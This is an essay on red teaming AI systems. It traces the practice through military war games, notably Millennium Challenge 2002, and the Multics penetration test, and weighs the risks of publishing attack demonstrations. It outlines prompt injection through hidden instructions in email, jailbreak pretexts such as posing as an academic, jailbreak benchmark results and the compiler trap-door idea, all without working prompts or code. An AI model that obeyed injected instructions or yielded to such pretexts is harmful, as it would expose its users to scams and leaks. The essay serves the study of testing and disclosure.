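# Red teaming of AI systems: its debt to military simulation and the risk of publishing attack demonstrations

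## What red teaming is and what is at issue in publishing its results

Red teaming means assigning people or programs to act as the adversary of a plan or system, to expose its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attackers are the red team and the defenders the blue team. The colours come from war games. In the tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). American military planners kept the scheme during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency applied it to classified computer systems in the 1980s. AI developers took the term from computer security.

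An AI red team might try to talk a chatbot into giving advice on poisons, or to make an AI office assistant leak its owner's email. If it succeeds, it has an attack demonstration, which is evidence that somebody can break the system or use it to do harm. The developer needs that evidence to repair the system. Other developers, customers and governments also have reasons to want it, as do attackers. People in computer security have long argued about how much of this evidence to publish, and AI researchers now do too.

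### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

People often use "red teaming" for any test of an AI system, which blurs it with some older practices.

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and compares the scores. In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that writes such tests, released one for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's protections. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then reworked with known attack techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They invented no attacks of their own, because a benchmark has to test every system in the same way.

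A red team looks for harms that nobody has listed yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a spoken scam from start to finish. A benchmark would have been little use for this, because its questions cover only harms that somebody has already written down.

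Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a computer system, network or application to find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. For example, a hospital might hire a firm to break into its patient-records server and list the unpatched machines. A red team at the same hospital would pursue a goal that a real intruder might have, using whatever route worked, perhaps a phone call to the help desk, and would watch whether the staff noticed.

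*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its safety policy, which does not require attacking anything.

Automation has made red teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes attacks, a target model answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer broke the rules. This is still red teaming while the attacking model keeps searching for new inputs, but it becomes hard to tell from a benchmark once someone fixes those inputs in a list and reports the results as a percentage.

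The percentage also depends on the judge. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed 23 tools and related resources. More than half of the tools relied on AI judges, and their documentation did not guarantee that the judges were reliable. Maple and colleagues measured their own judges and found that they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

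### Competing definitions for AI

The main disagreement is about what the red team should attack: the model alone, or everything around it, including the people who use it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) comes from an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", aimed at finding harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The definition covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as model outputs. In one of the Forum's cases, Google DeepMind tested only outputs, using one language model to write some 500,000 questions to provoke another into offensive or otherwise harmful replies. In another, more than 20 Microsoft experts probed the raw GPT-4 model, and then more than 50 probed Bing Chat, the search assistant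 built on it, with protections in place. The second group already had a list of risks from the first round and still found new ones, which is decent evidence for testing the product as well as the model.

In CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), Jessica Ji contrasts a narrow and a broad sense of the term. In the narrow sense, red teaming means typing prompts until a chatbot misbehaves, a usage that the public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference that summer did much to spread. The broad sense also covers security threats, such as an intruder stealing the model, extracting private data through a connected service, or poisoning the training data. Ji favours the broad sense but insists that red teaming is only one phase of testing and cannot replace the others.

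The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". Majumdar and colleagues start from a similar working definition but argue that it is too narrow. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, and that testing a finished model comes too late for that. They want teams that include lawyers, managers and domain experts to do "micro-level" work on the model and "macro-level" work on the whole system, from the first proposal to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

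An example from Bullwinkel and colleagues shows how the choice of definition affects what a red team finds. A company has an assistant that summarises incoming email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and shows its user a malicious link. A red team that only chats with the model may never find this weakness, because it lies in the connection between the model and email from strangers. A team working to the Forum's definition should find it. A team following Majumdar and colleagues would also have asked, months earlier, what the assistant should be allowed to read and how staff would treat its links. But their definition is so broad that almost any meeting where people raise doubts could count as red teaming, and a regulator who required red teaming would have trouble telling whether it had happened.

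People disagree about whether red teaming requires an adversary. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who stumble into a failure with no bad intent. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that some red-teamers and researchers think it does not always require them. Given this disagreement, Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), ask what definition the organisers of each exercise used and what they counted as success.

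Under any of these definitions, a red team can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, as CSET stresses in the same piece. Readers often take "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee, when it means only that someone looked for weaknesses.

### Threat models, safeguards and uplift

Before a red team starts, someone has to choose a threat model, which describes the attacker the team will imitate: who they are, what they want, and what skills, access and resources they have. CSET gives the example of a bank testing its vault. A bank that fears burglars gives the red team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker persuading an employee to open the door gives the team personnel files. Passing the burglary test doesn't show that the vault is safe from the smooth talker. Similarly, the attacker in the MLCommons benchmark can send a model only one text message and read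 one reply, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model resists someone who continues the conversation for an hour. Among large developers, the usual threat models include help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs or outputs, or restricting who has access. A jailbreak is a way of getting past safeguards. Most jailbreaks work only for some requests, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

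A successful jailbreak still leaves open whether the attacker gained anything. That depends on the baseline, which is what the attacker could already do without the model or the finding, for example with a search engine and a library card. Uplift is how much further the attacker gets than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

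U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people fail completely without the AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people a capability they lacked. They would also test the AI alone to see whether people contributed anything beyond passing on its answers.

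The ratio can mislead when few people succeed unaided. If one novice in a thousand succeeds unaided and five succeed with help, U is 5, but 995 still fail. Whether that is alarming depends on the size of the harm and on how many people try. A more basic problem is that U is rarely measured. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears, and that the reports seldom include a baseline. Anthropic conceded in its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's paper that a single worrying output is not enough on its own to cause real-world harm.

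### What a publication can contain

Publications about attacks differ a great deal in how much they give away, and it helps to think of three levels.

At the first level, a publication reports that an attack is possible and perhaps how often it works. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study that used software flaws not yet public, stays at this level. Its public release contains anonymised outcomes and aggregate figures but leaves out the targets, the exploit instructions and the patches. As a result, outsiders cannot rerun the experiments, a drawback acknowledged in the study.

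The second level adds an outline of how the attack works. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, names the general pretexts that succeeded, such as posing as an academic or describing the exchange as a simulation. It withholds the exact wording, which researchers can request. An arrangement in which the holder checks applicants before releasing such details is called managed access.

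At the third level, anyone can download a working tool or dataset. JailbreakBench, an open benchmark that Maple and colleagues discuss, requires submitters to release their attack material openly so that others can reproduce the results.

Researchers have not settled on a norm for publishing attack material. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking: 27 released their code or prompts and 27 did not. The papers that withheld material were no more likely to take a specific countermeasure, such as reporting the flaw, restricting access or giving defenders tailored advice. Only four in each group did so. Nineteen of the papers that released material acknowledged that it could help attackers, compared with 12 of those that withheld it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many researchers who publish no code have reasons other than safety.

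The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories fit the levels well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a working attack tool belongs in this category. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, even without specifics, because a capable reader can fill in the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

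On this view, even the first level carries some risk. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. A table of which models fail most often on which kinds of weapon contains no instructions, but it still shows an attacker where to begin. Maple and colleagues publish results on mass-casualty weapons only as an average over all the systems they tested, and expect to keep doing so in future releases. They expect to name individual systems in their results on child sexual exploitation once they can attach margins of error, because child-safety experts told them that the organisations that respond to such abuse would find the figures valuable.

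### The case for publishing and the case for silence

One reason to withhold attack demonstrations is that publication cannot be undone. A reader can copy in seconds an attack prompt that took an expert weeks to find, and the prompt may work on several companies' models. Developers need longer to fix the weakness, if a fix exists. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards attack research, and reports that attack studies outnumber defence studies by 1.24 to 1 in 1,162 citations drawn from 16 review papers. The imbalance is modest, and Zhang does not claim that the numbers should be equal, but it does mean that we cannot assume a defence will be ready for a new attack. Another reason to withhold results is that developers can train a model to pass a published test without making it any safer.

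People who favour publication answer that attackers often know the methods already. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the mathematically optimised ones that get so much attention from researchers. A developer who suppresses a report of a handmade jailbreak therefore hides it mainly from customers and other developers, rather than from the people who use it. Other developers have a direct interest in these reports because a flaw in one model frequently turns up in another, and Majumdar and colleagues want coordination centres to pass each report to everyone it affects. Secrecy also makes poor red teaming harder to detect. The 17 practitioners whom Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* agreed that a useful report needs the threat model, the details of the method,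 the harms found and information defenders can act on, though much of that would interest an attacker too. Even Bostrom, who does not favour publishing everything, warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

Both arguments can be right about different findings. A good deal depends on what attackers already know. A jailbreak that has been on a forum for a year gives them little when it reappears in a journal, while a new one may give them a lot. *ADVERSA* relied on this reasoning when it reported no flaws to the companies concerned before publication, on the ground that the pretexts were common knowledge. It also matters whether information is what attackers lack, a consideration Maple and colleagues include in their own review. Someone with the recipe for a weapon still can't make it without a laboratory, whereas the instructions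 for a jailbreak are nearly all an attacker needs.

The remaining question is whether anyone can fix the flaw. Software security researchers have for years used a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure, in which the finder publishes a flaw in detail without waiting for the maker. The compromise, called coordinated disclosure, is to tell the maker first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay, the embargo. This works best when the maker can send a repair to every user. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least change the safeguards there. But all eight systems in the MLCommons test were open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and keep, and their developers can't patch the copies already on other people's machines.

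## Millennium Challenge 2002: how a military red team works and how it can be overruled

Whether a red team has any findings to publish depends on how the organisers run the exercise. Armed forces have the longest experience of running such exercises, and their best-known cautionary tale is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game in which the red team sank much of the blue fleet and the organisers returned most of it to the game.

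### From Kriegsspiel to the Pentagon

The Prussian army's game was called Kriegsspiel, German for "war game". In the version the officer Georg von Reisswitz published in 1824, the two sides wrote orders for units on a map and handed them to an umpire. The umpire moved the pieces, showed each side only the enemy troops its own units could see, and settled fights with dice and casualty tables. Players had to act on partial information against someone who was trying to beat them. Later in the century, some Prussian officers dropped most of the tables and let an experienced umpire judge the outcomes himself, which made the game faster but its results much more dependent on the umpire.

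In the early 1960s, American strategists simulated Cold War crises at the Pentagon and at the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US military. Red now stood for the Soviet Union. The method soon spread beyond battles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, set up a red team and a blue team to explore which company should win an aircraft contract, and other players simulated negotiations over an arms control treaty.

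Many such games were free-form, meaning that players could propose any move and the umpires worked out its consequences. In the RAND note *On Free-Form Gaming*, William Jones (1985) wrote that these games were useful for studying a crisis if the players collectively knew the subject. He also warned that they cannot reproduce all the staff work of a real crisis and can rarely follow one from beginning to end.

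### The parts of a war game

Besides the red and blue teams, a war game needs exercise control, the neutral staff who run it. They write the scenario, which covers the place and time, each side's forces and the events that led to the crisis. They also set the rules, such as how far a ship can sail in an hour, and decide what happens when the two sides meet, now usually with the help of computer models.

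In free play, each side does whatever it thinks will win, within the rules. In scripted play, exercise control decides beforehand what will happen. Scripting is useful when, for example, a brigade needs to practise crossing a river, which it can't do if red destroys its boats the night before. But the crossing's success is scripted, so it isn't evidence that the brigade could cross against real opposition. After the exercise, everyone meets for an after-action review to go over what each side did and why.

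*Six Rules for Wargaming*, by Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge in War on the Rocks, uses the Naval War College's distinctions between war games, exercises and experiments. A war game involves no real forces and depends on the players' decisions. An exercise rehearses procedures with real forces or staff, while an experiment tests a hypothesis in a repeatable way. Millennium Challenge combined all three. Anderson and Dilegge, who both did red-team work in connection with it, advise against ever doing so, because nobody can then tell which part produced the result.

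### The plan for Millennium Challenge

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together, spent two years and about $250 million on it. The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that 13,500 service members took part at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites.

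The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information and technology would let American forces win quickly. Operational net assessment, one of the supporting concepts, was an attempt to describe the enemy as a connected system, including its politics and economy, so that commanders could choose the actions with the greatest effect.

The scenario was set in 2007. A renegade general in a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq had seized some disputed islands and was charging ships for passage. Blue, with 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had to secure the shipping lanes and deal with the general's chemical weapons. Red had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who was sceptical of the new concepts. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally picked him as a "devious sort of guy". Another retired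 general, Gary Luck, led exercise control.

In the previous year's game, exercise control had told Van Riper that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although blue never knew where they were. The staff had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, he was promised free play the next time, and on the eve of Millennium Challenge Kernan said publicly that red had "the ability to win here".

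### The attack

Blue sent red an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender and expired on the morning of 27 July. Van Riper expected blue to invade when it expired. Because the Bush administration had recently announced a doctrine of striking threats preemptively, he decided to attack first.

Van Riper knew that blue could intercept almost any electronic message, so he sent few. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) describes sending the most sensitive orders by courier and signalling to pilots with lights in airfield towers. The day before the deadline, he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use and saw no reaction from blue. An intelligence summary dated 15 July had already described training that looked like preparation for near-simultaneous strikes on a valuable American ship.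 Van Riper later asked why blue's net assessment had not recognised the threat.

Once the fleet was in range, red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives closed in. The volume overwhelmed the fleet's defences. In Zenko's account, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Bell admitted that red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper said the whole attack took five or ten minutes.

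### The restart

Luck telephoned Kernan with the news. Paratroops and marines were waiting at real bases for a live landing, and the organisers had only 36 hours to stage it. The landing needed a fleet, so Kernan told exercise control to refloat the ships.

In exercise control's revised count, only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had judged the simulated losses to be far heavier. He then learned that a fault in the models had stopped blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, so he removed every hit by those missiles, which saved one cruiser. According to Van Riper's report, exercise control had based its count on the fewest ships blue needed to continue.

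If exercise control had only restored the ships, red could have attacked again. But it also took away much of red's freedom to act, and Van Riper recorded the instructions and the reasons the staff gave for them.

| Date in 2002 | Instruction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | At night, red's ground forces may not start a fight, but blue's may | Too few staff for round-the-clock play |
| 29 July | The exercise director gives orders to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper | Blue has not yet created the conditions for its landings |
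| 29 July | Red may not use chemical weapons | It would not suit the character of red's fictional general |
| 1 August | Red still may not use them | Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise |
| 5 August | Red surrenders two of the four disputed islands | Blue cannot gather enough force against the defenders |
| 5 to 9 August | Red's general appears at a scripted location each day until his scheduled death | Blue's sensors cannot find him |

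Red was told in one message to switch on its air-defence radars and absorb the expected strikes. If any defences survived, the staff would turn them off in the simulation. Red was not allowed to shoot at the aircraft bringing in blue's troops. On 3 August the staff gave blue's senior adviser control of where red's chemical weapons were located.

Van Riper went to Kernan, who told him that he was playing out of character and that a real opponent would never have done what he did. Six days into the event, Van Riper stepped down as red commander and stayed on as an adviser. Blue then achieved most of its objectives.

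His report, dated 12 August, is more nuanced than the word "rigged", which people soon used to describe the exercise. He graded each limitation by how much it damaged the assessment. For example, he considered the pro-blue bias of the simulated news network minor. He was most critical of the period after 29 July, when blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy, and he found it hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess a concept. He also emailed his concerns to colleagues, and someone leaked the email to the *Army Times*.

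### The organisers' reply

Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise when it was mainly an experiment, with many concepts to test on a fixed timetable. Real commanders who found chemicals on a landing zone would wait or go elsewhere, he explained, but he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours and could land only in certain training areas. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a side that is destroyed on the first day and not revived contributes nothing to the rest of the experiment.

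This is a good defence of refloating the ships. Zenko, who is critical of the organisers, gave much the same defence to the journalist Nate Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

Kernan also doubted that the attack would have worked in reality. The real ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes, and when the staff moved the simulated fleet to match them, they put it just off the enemy coast instead of over the horizon, where the navy said it would normally fight. The staff had also switched off some simulated self-defence systems because they kept attacking civilian traffic. The retired officer's recount had dealt with neither problem. So the game is poor evidence that a real carrier group would have lost 19 ships in ten minutes. But neither fault explains why blue missed the preparations for the attack, and that failure matters for a concept that relied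 on superior information.

What came next is much harder to defend. A tight timetable can justify clearing the way for a landing, but a landing made that way is no evidence that the concept works. Kernan insisted "emphatically" that nobody had settled the outcome in advance. Yet Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, as Zenko quotes it, that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a blue victory.

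U.S. Joint Forces Command sounded more confident elsewhere. In a summary, it called the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Nate Jones notes that the final report rated the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". According to Anderson and Dilegge, the deputy commander publicly called the concepts "validated", but Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward.

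### What the Pentagon published and withheld

At the September briefing, Kernan said he expected that much of Van Riper's report, which Van Riper had classified as secret, could be released. The report was not released until 2024. Nate Jones had requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government records. Five agencies reviewed the report during the eleven-year wait (National Security Archive, 2024). The command's own final report took about a decade to become public.

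Most of this secrecy seems to have protected little. By September 2002 reporters were asking Kernan in public about the cruise missiles and the sunken fleet, so adversaries could already get the idea from newspapers. The released copy still has gaps, apparently including the numbers and types of missiles that red fired. Those details would help someone planning a real attack, and readers can follow the dispute without them. Since the idea, in Bostrom's terms, was already public, the censors could have withheld only the data. They also withheld the dated list of instructions to red, which outsiders needed to judge the command's claims. Van Riper told Nate Jones that officials could have released the report with its present redactions "the next day".

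The delay mattered because the invasion of Iraq was only months away. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan to write down the game's lessons for the war. Jones thinks Van Riper's findings foreshadowed it. The parallel is loose, since Iraq never attacked an American fleet this way, but insurgents there used simple methods against a technologically superior force.

### The Army's red-team school

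In 2004 the US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, a Pentagon team had found that groupthink and rigid preconceptions were slowing American commanders' response to insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. To counter this, the school taught officers to criticise their own side's assumptions. Its core subjects, as listed in *University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies* by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), are applied critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and reflection, and the reduction of groupthink.

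Oren (2026), an Army Reserve officer, describes some red-team techniques in *Maximize Your Returns*. A devil's advocate argues against a plan to expose hasty conclusions. In "four ways of seeing", planners ask how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. Oren's example is the Allied deception of 1944. Allied planners understood what German commanders believed about the Allies, and invented an army under General Patton that seemed to threaten the Pas-de-Calais. German troops stayed there while the Allies landed in Normandy.

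A red team of this kind can start work before there is anything to simulate, and it is cheap. The school's budget was $2.5 million, a hundredth of the cost of Millennium Challenge. But such a team cannot test whether a missile salvo would get through. Majumdar and colleagues draw on the school's tradition when they describe red teaming as critical thinking, although the practice of playing the enemy is almost two centuries older than the school.

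In 2020 the Army moved to close the school and spend the money on other priorities. Bryce Hoffman, its first civilian graduate, objected that it was widely considered the "gold-standard" of red-team training. Oren dates the loss of funding to October 2021 and wants the Army to set up a formal school again. In September 2024 he searched the Army's records and found only 235 positions for trained red-teamers across the active force, National Guard and Reserve. But his evidence that red-teamers improve plans consists mostly of interviews and historical successes, some from long before the school existed. He does not compare plans made with and without a red team.

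### Four conditions of an informative red team

The dispute over Millennium Challenge suggests four conditions for a red team to produce meaningful results, and they apply equally to AI exercises such as the one at DEF CON in 2023.

Red must be free to choose its actions. Kernan was right that every game has limits, but their timing matters. A red team can plan around limits it knows about from the start, much as a real enemy plans around geography. A limit imposed because red is winning removes the result the game was about to produce. If the organisers have to step in anyway, they can record what red was going to do and what it would probably have achieved. Anderson and Dilegge say that exercise control promised to include the earlier runs in its analysis and did not, but Zenko says that the command did describe the initial surprise in its final report.

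The red team and the people who judge the outcome must also be independent of the side under test. Anderson and Dilegge write that at Millennium Challenge, staff who had developed the concepts oversaw red, blue and exercise control, and then ran the analysis. Independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller trials, and the command replaced those analysts with its own. An independent red team need not be neutral. Van Riper wanted to discredit the concepts, which is no drawback in an adversary as long as someone else judges the outcome.

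Unrealistic rules can favour either side. Red benefited when the fleet appeared close to shore with some of its defences off. Blue had an airborne laser and other equipment that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007. By Van Riper's count, Blue also fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than would have been available even if deliveries had come a year early, and he warned against drawing any conclusion from its success in missile defence. Every simulation has such errors, but organisers can check whether a known error would have changed the result, as the retired naval officer did with the air-launched missiles.

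Finally, somebody must have a duty to act on what the red team finds. The command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which left out the possibility of abandoning it. In a commentary on Millennium Challenge, U.S. Naval Institute (2002) recalls an earlier failure to heed a game's results. In a Japanese game before the Battle of Midway, several of Japan's carriers sank, and the umpires cancelled the losses to spare their superiors' feelings. American forces then sank the carriers in the battle. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders at Joint Forces Command and never received a response. Although nobody had required him to, Bell did act on his defeat, and he estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

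## The Multics penetration test and the rise of coordinated disclosure

Early military computers were fairly easy to guard. They ran one job at a time, so the armed forces could lock the machine in a room and admit only people with a security clearance. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, made this much harder. A time-sharing computer switches between many users' programs so quickly that each user seems to have the machine to themselves. The users may sit at distant terminals, and a clerk without clearance may have data in the same memory as a war planner. Only the operating system, the software that manages the computer's resources, separates the two. The Pentagon had to find out whether that software could stop someone who was trying to get past it.

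### From locked rooms to the malicious user

In 1967 the Department of Defense set up a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of RAND. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), distinguished closed systems, where every user has clearance and works at a guarded terminal, from open ones, which also serve uncleared users over unprotected lines. The task force thought existing technology could secure a closed system but not an open one.

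Ware's group wanted outsiders to test each system before it handled secrets. The team certifying a design was to be independent of the designers, the maintenance staff and the agency that would use the system. For sensitive systems, some of the "deliberate diagnostic attempts at penetration" were to come without warning. The group also wanted every system to run a program with only an ordinary user's privileges that repeatedly tried to break the rules. If the program succeeded, the computer was to withhold all information from its users until someone had investigated.

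The Pentagon classified the Defense Science Board report as confidential because it worried that readers would take it for official policy, although, according to its cover note, a well-stocked technical library held everything in it. Officials declassified the report in 1975, and RAND reissued it in 1979. Ware wrote in a foreword to the reissue that civil agencies and industry had generally had no access to the original. A foreign spy could have assembled the same facts from published sources, so the secrecy probably did the most harm to civilian computer owners with the same problem.

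The Air Force soon commissioned its own study. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the adversary as a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system that is supposed to confine them. Manufacturers had not designed for such a user because they assumed that violations would be accidents. A deliberate attack seemed unrealistic in the commercial market, where most of their customers were. The Air Force therefore had to buy separate computers for each level of secrecy or clear every user to the highest level. Anderson's panel thought that secure shared systems might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40 percent.

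By then the armed forces had "tiger teams", groups that broke into computer systems to test them. No known tiger team had ever failed, yet Anderson questioned their value. A team's findings depend heavily on who is in it, and repairing the flaws it finds leaves the ones it missed. The panel wanted manufacturers to design security in from the start, beginning with a precise model of what the system should allow.

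### The test of Multics

The most promising system to build on was Multics, a time-sharing system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and sold by Honeywell. Its designers had made security a goal from the beginning. The Air Force wanted to use Multics at a Pentagon computing centre that served users with different clearances, and offered Honeywell a project to strengthen its security. Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that the Air Force then had Multics attacked to show that it was not secure enough.

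Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, and Roger Schell, a major who had managed Anderson's study, ran the test with support from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor. Both had earlier helped to develop Multics at MIT. Like Van Riper, they had opinions about what they were testing. A tester's opinions matter less in computing than in a war game, because no umpire has to rule on whether a break-in would have worked.

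*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) lists the team's four tasks: to look for vulnerabilities, to estimate what it would take to certify the system, to suggest interim improvements for a setting where every user had some clearance, and to find out whether Multics could support a "reference monitor". The reference monitor, an idea from Anderson's panel, is a component that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough to prove correct.

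The team's ground rule was to do no real harm. The Air Force bought ordinary computer time at MIT under a contract that allowed security testing, and the team used no privileged accounts there. Like any other user at MIT, it could read the source code. It practised its attacks on a second Multics, at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, because a crash at MIT would have revealed them, though typing errors still crashed the MIT system twice. Karger and Schell kept the attack programs encrypted when they weren't running them, and locked their notes and the decrypted password files in a safe approved for top-secret papers.

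They found flaws of three kinds:

- **Hardware.** In one unusual case, the processor failed to check whether a program had permission for what it was doing.
- **Software.** Privileged parts of the operating system did not properly check what ordinary programs passed to them, so a user could get the system to read or change protected memory. Other openings came from design shortcuts that had looked unimportant.
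- **Procedures.** Once inside, the team could assume another user's identity, copy the scrambled password file, and reset the dates that would have shown that someone had altered a file.

Karger and Schell wrote that passwords and audit records were "security blankets" as long as the underlying controls did not work. The penetration had taken relatively little effort. They had not tried to find more than one flaw in each area and never examined large parts of the system, so the flaws they reported are a minimum.

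They still judged Multics significantly more secure than other commercial systems, though it could not withstand a deliberate attack. They thought an improved version could serve people with secret and top-secret clearances together, because all of them had already been vetted. A system open to uncleared users would need a version of Multics rebuilt around a small, provable core, which they called a security kernel.

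Honeywell made the interim improvements and, unusually, shipped them to every customer. A government evaluation gave the improved system a high security rating in 1985. The deeper redesign fared worse because the Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work in August 1976. Honeywell also claimed in a press release that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. The claim was false, and it resembles the later announcement that Millennium Challenge had "validated" its concepts.

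### The compiler trap door and Ken Thompson

Karger and Schell doubted that a professional spy would rely on such flaws, because a maintainer might repair one at any time. A spy would do better to use a flaw once to install a trap door, a hidden way in that works only for someone who knows the key. To find out whether Honeywell would notice, they planted a harmless one in the software under development at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Staff at General Motors, another Multics customer, found the trap door about a year after the report appeared, when it returned an odd error during a security audit. Karger and Schell also write that they left no trap doors behind, which seems accurate only if they excluded disarmed ones like this.

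The customer's natural defence against tampered machine code was to discard it and recompile the system from its source code, using a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source for this purpose. But Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could tamper with the compiler. It would then insert the trap door each time it translated the operating system, and its own hidden addition each time it translated a new compiler. An inspector could read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong. They did not build such a compiler, but they estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, which a foreign intelligence service could easily afford.

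Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, read about the idea and built it into an early version of Unix. He described the result in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers for a better citation. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a 1989 reprint.

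This is what Bostrom would call an idea hazard. A short passage with no code was enough for a capable reader to produce a working attack, and far more people then learned of the idea through the lecture than had seen the Air Force report. Defenders used the passage too. The US government came to require developers of systems in its highest security class to build new versions with a compiler kept under strict control, and Karger and Schell trace that rule to their warning. Thompson also meant his lecture as a warning. Nobody can say how many people secretly built a compromised compiler, so it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gained more.

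The original report also contained complete listings of several attack programs, including a working trap door, and anyone could order a copy. The Air Force delayed publication until every flaw used in the break-ins it described had been repaired. Those repairs left the listings, which most people would consider the most dangerous part of the report, of little use to attackers, but no repair to Multics could make the idea about compilers less useful to them.

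### Early disagreements about secrecy

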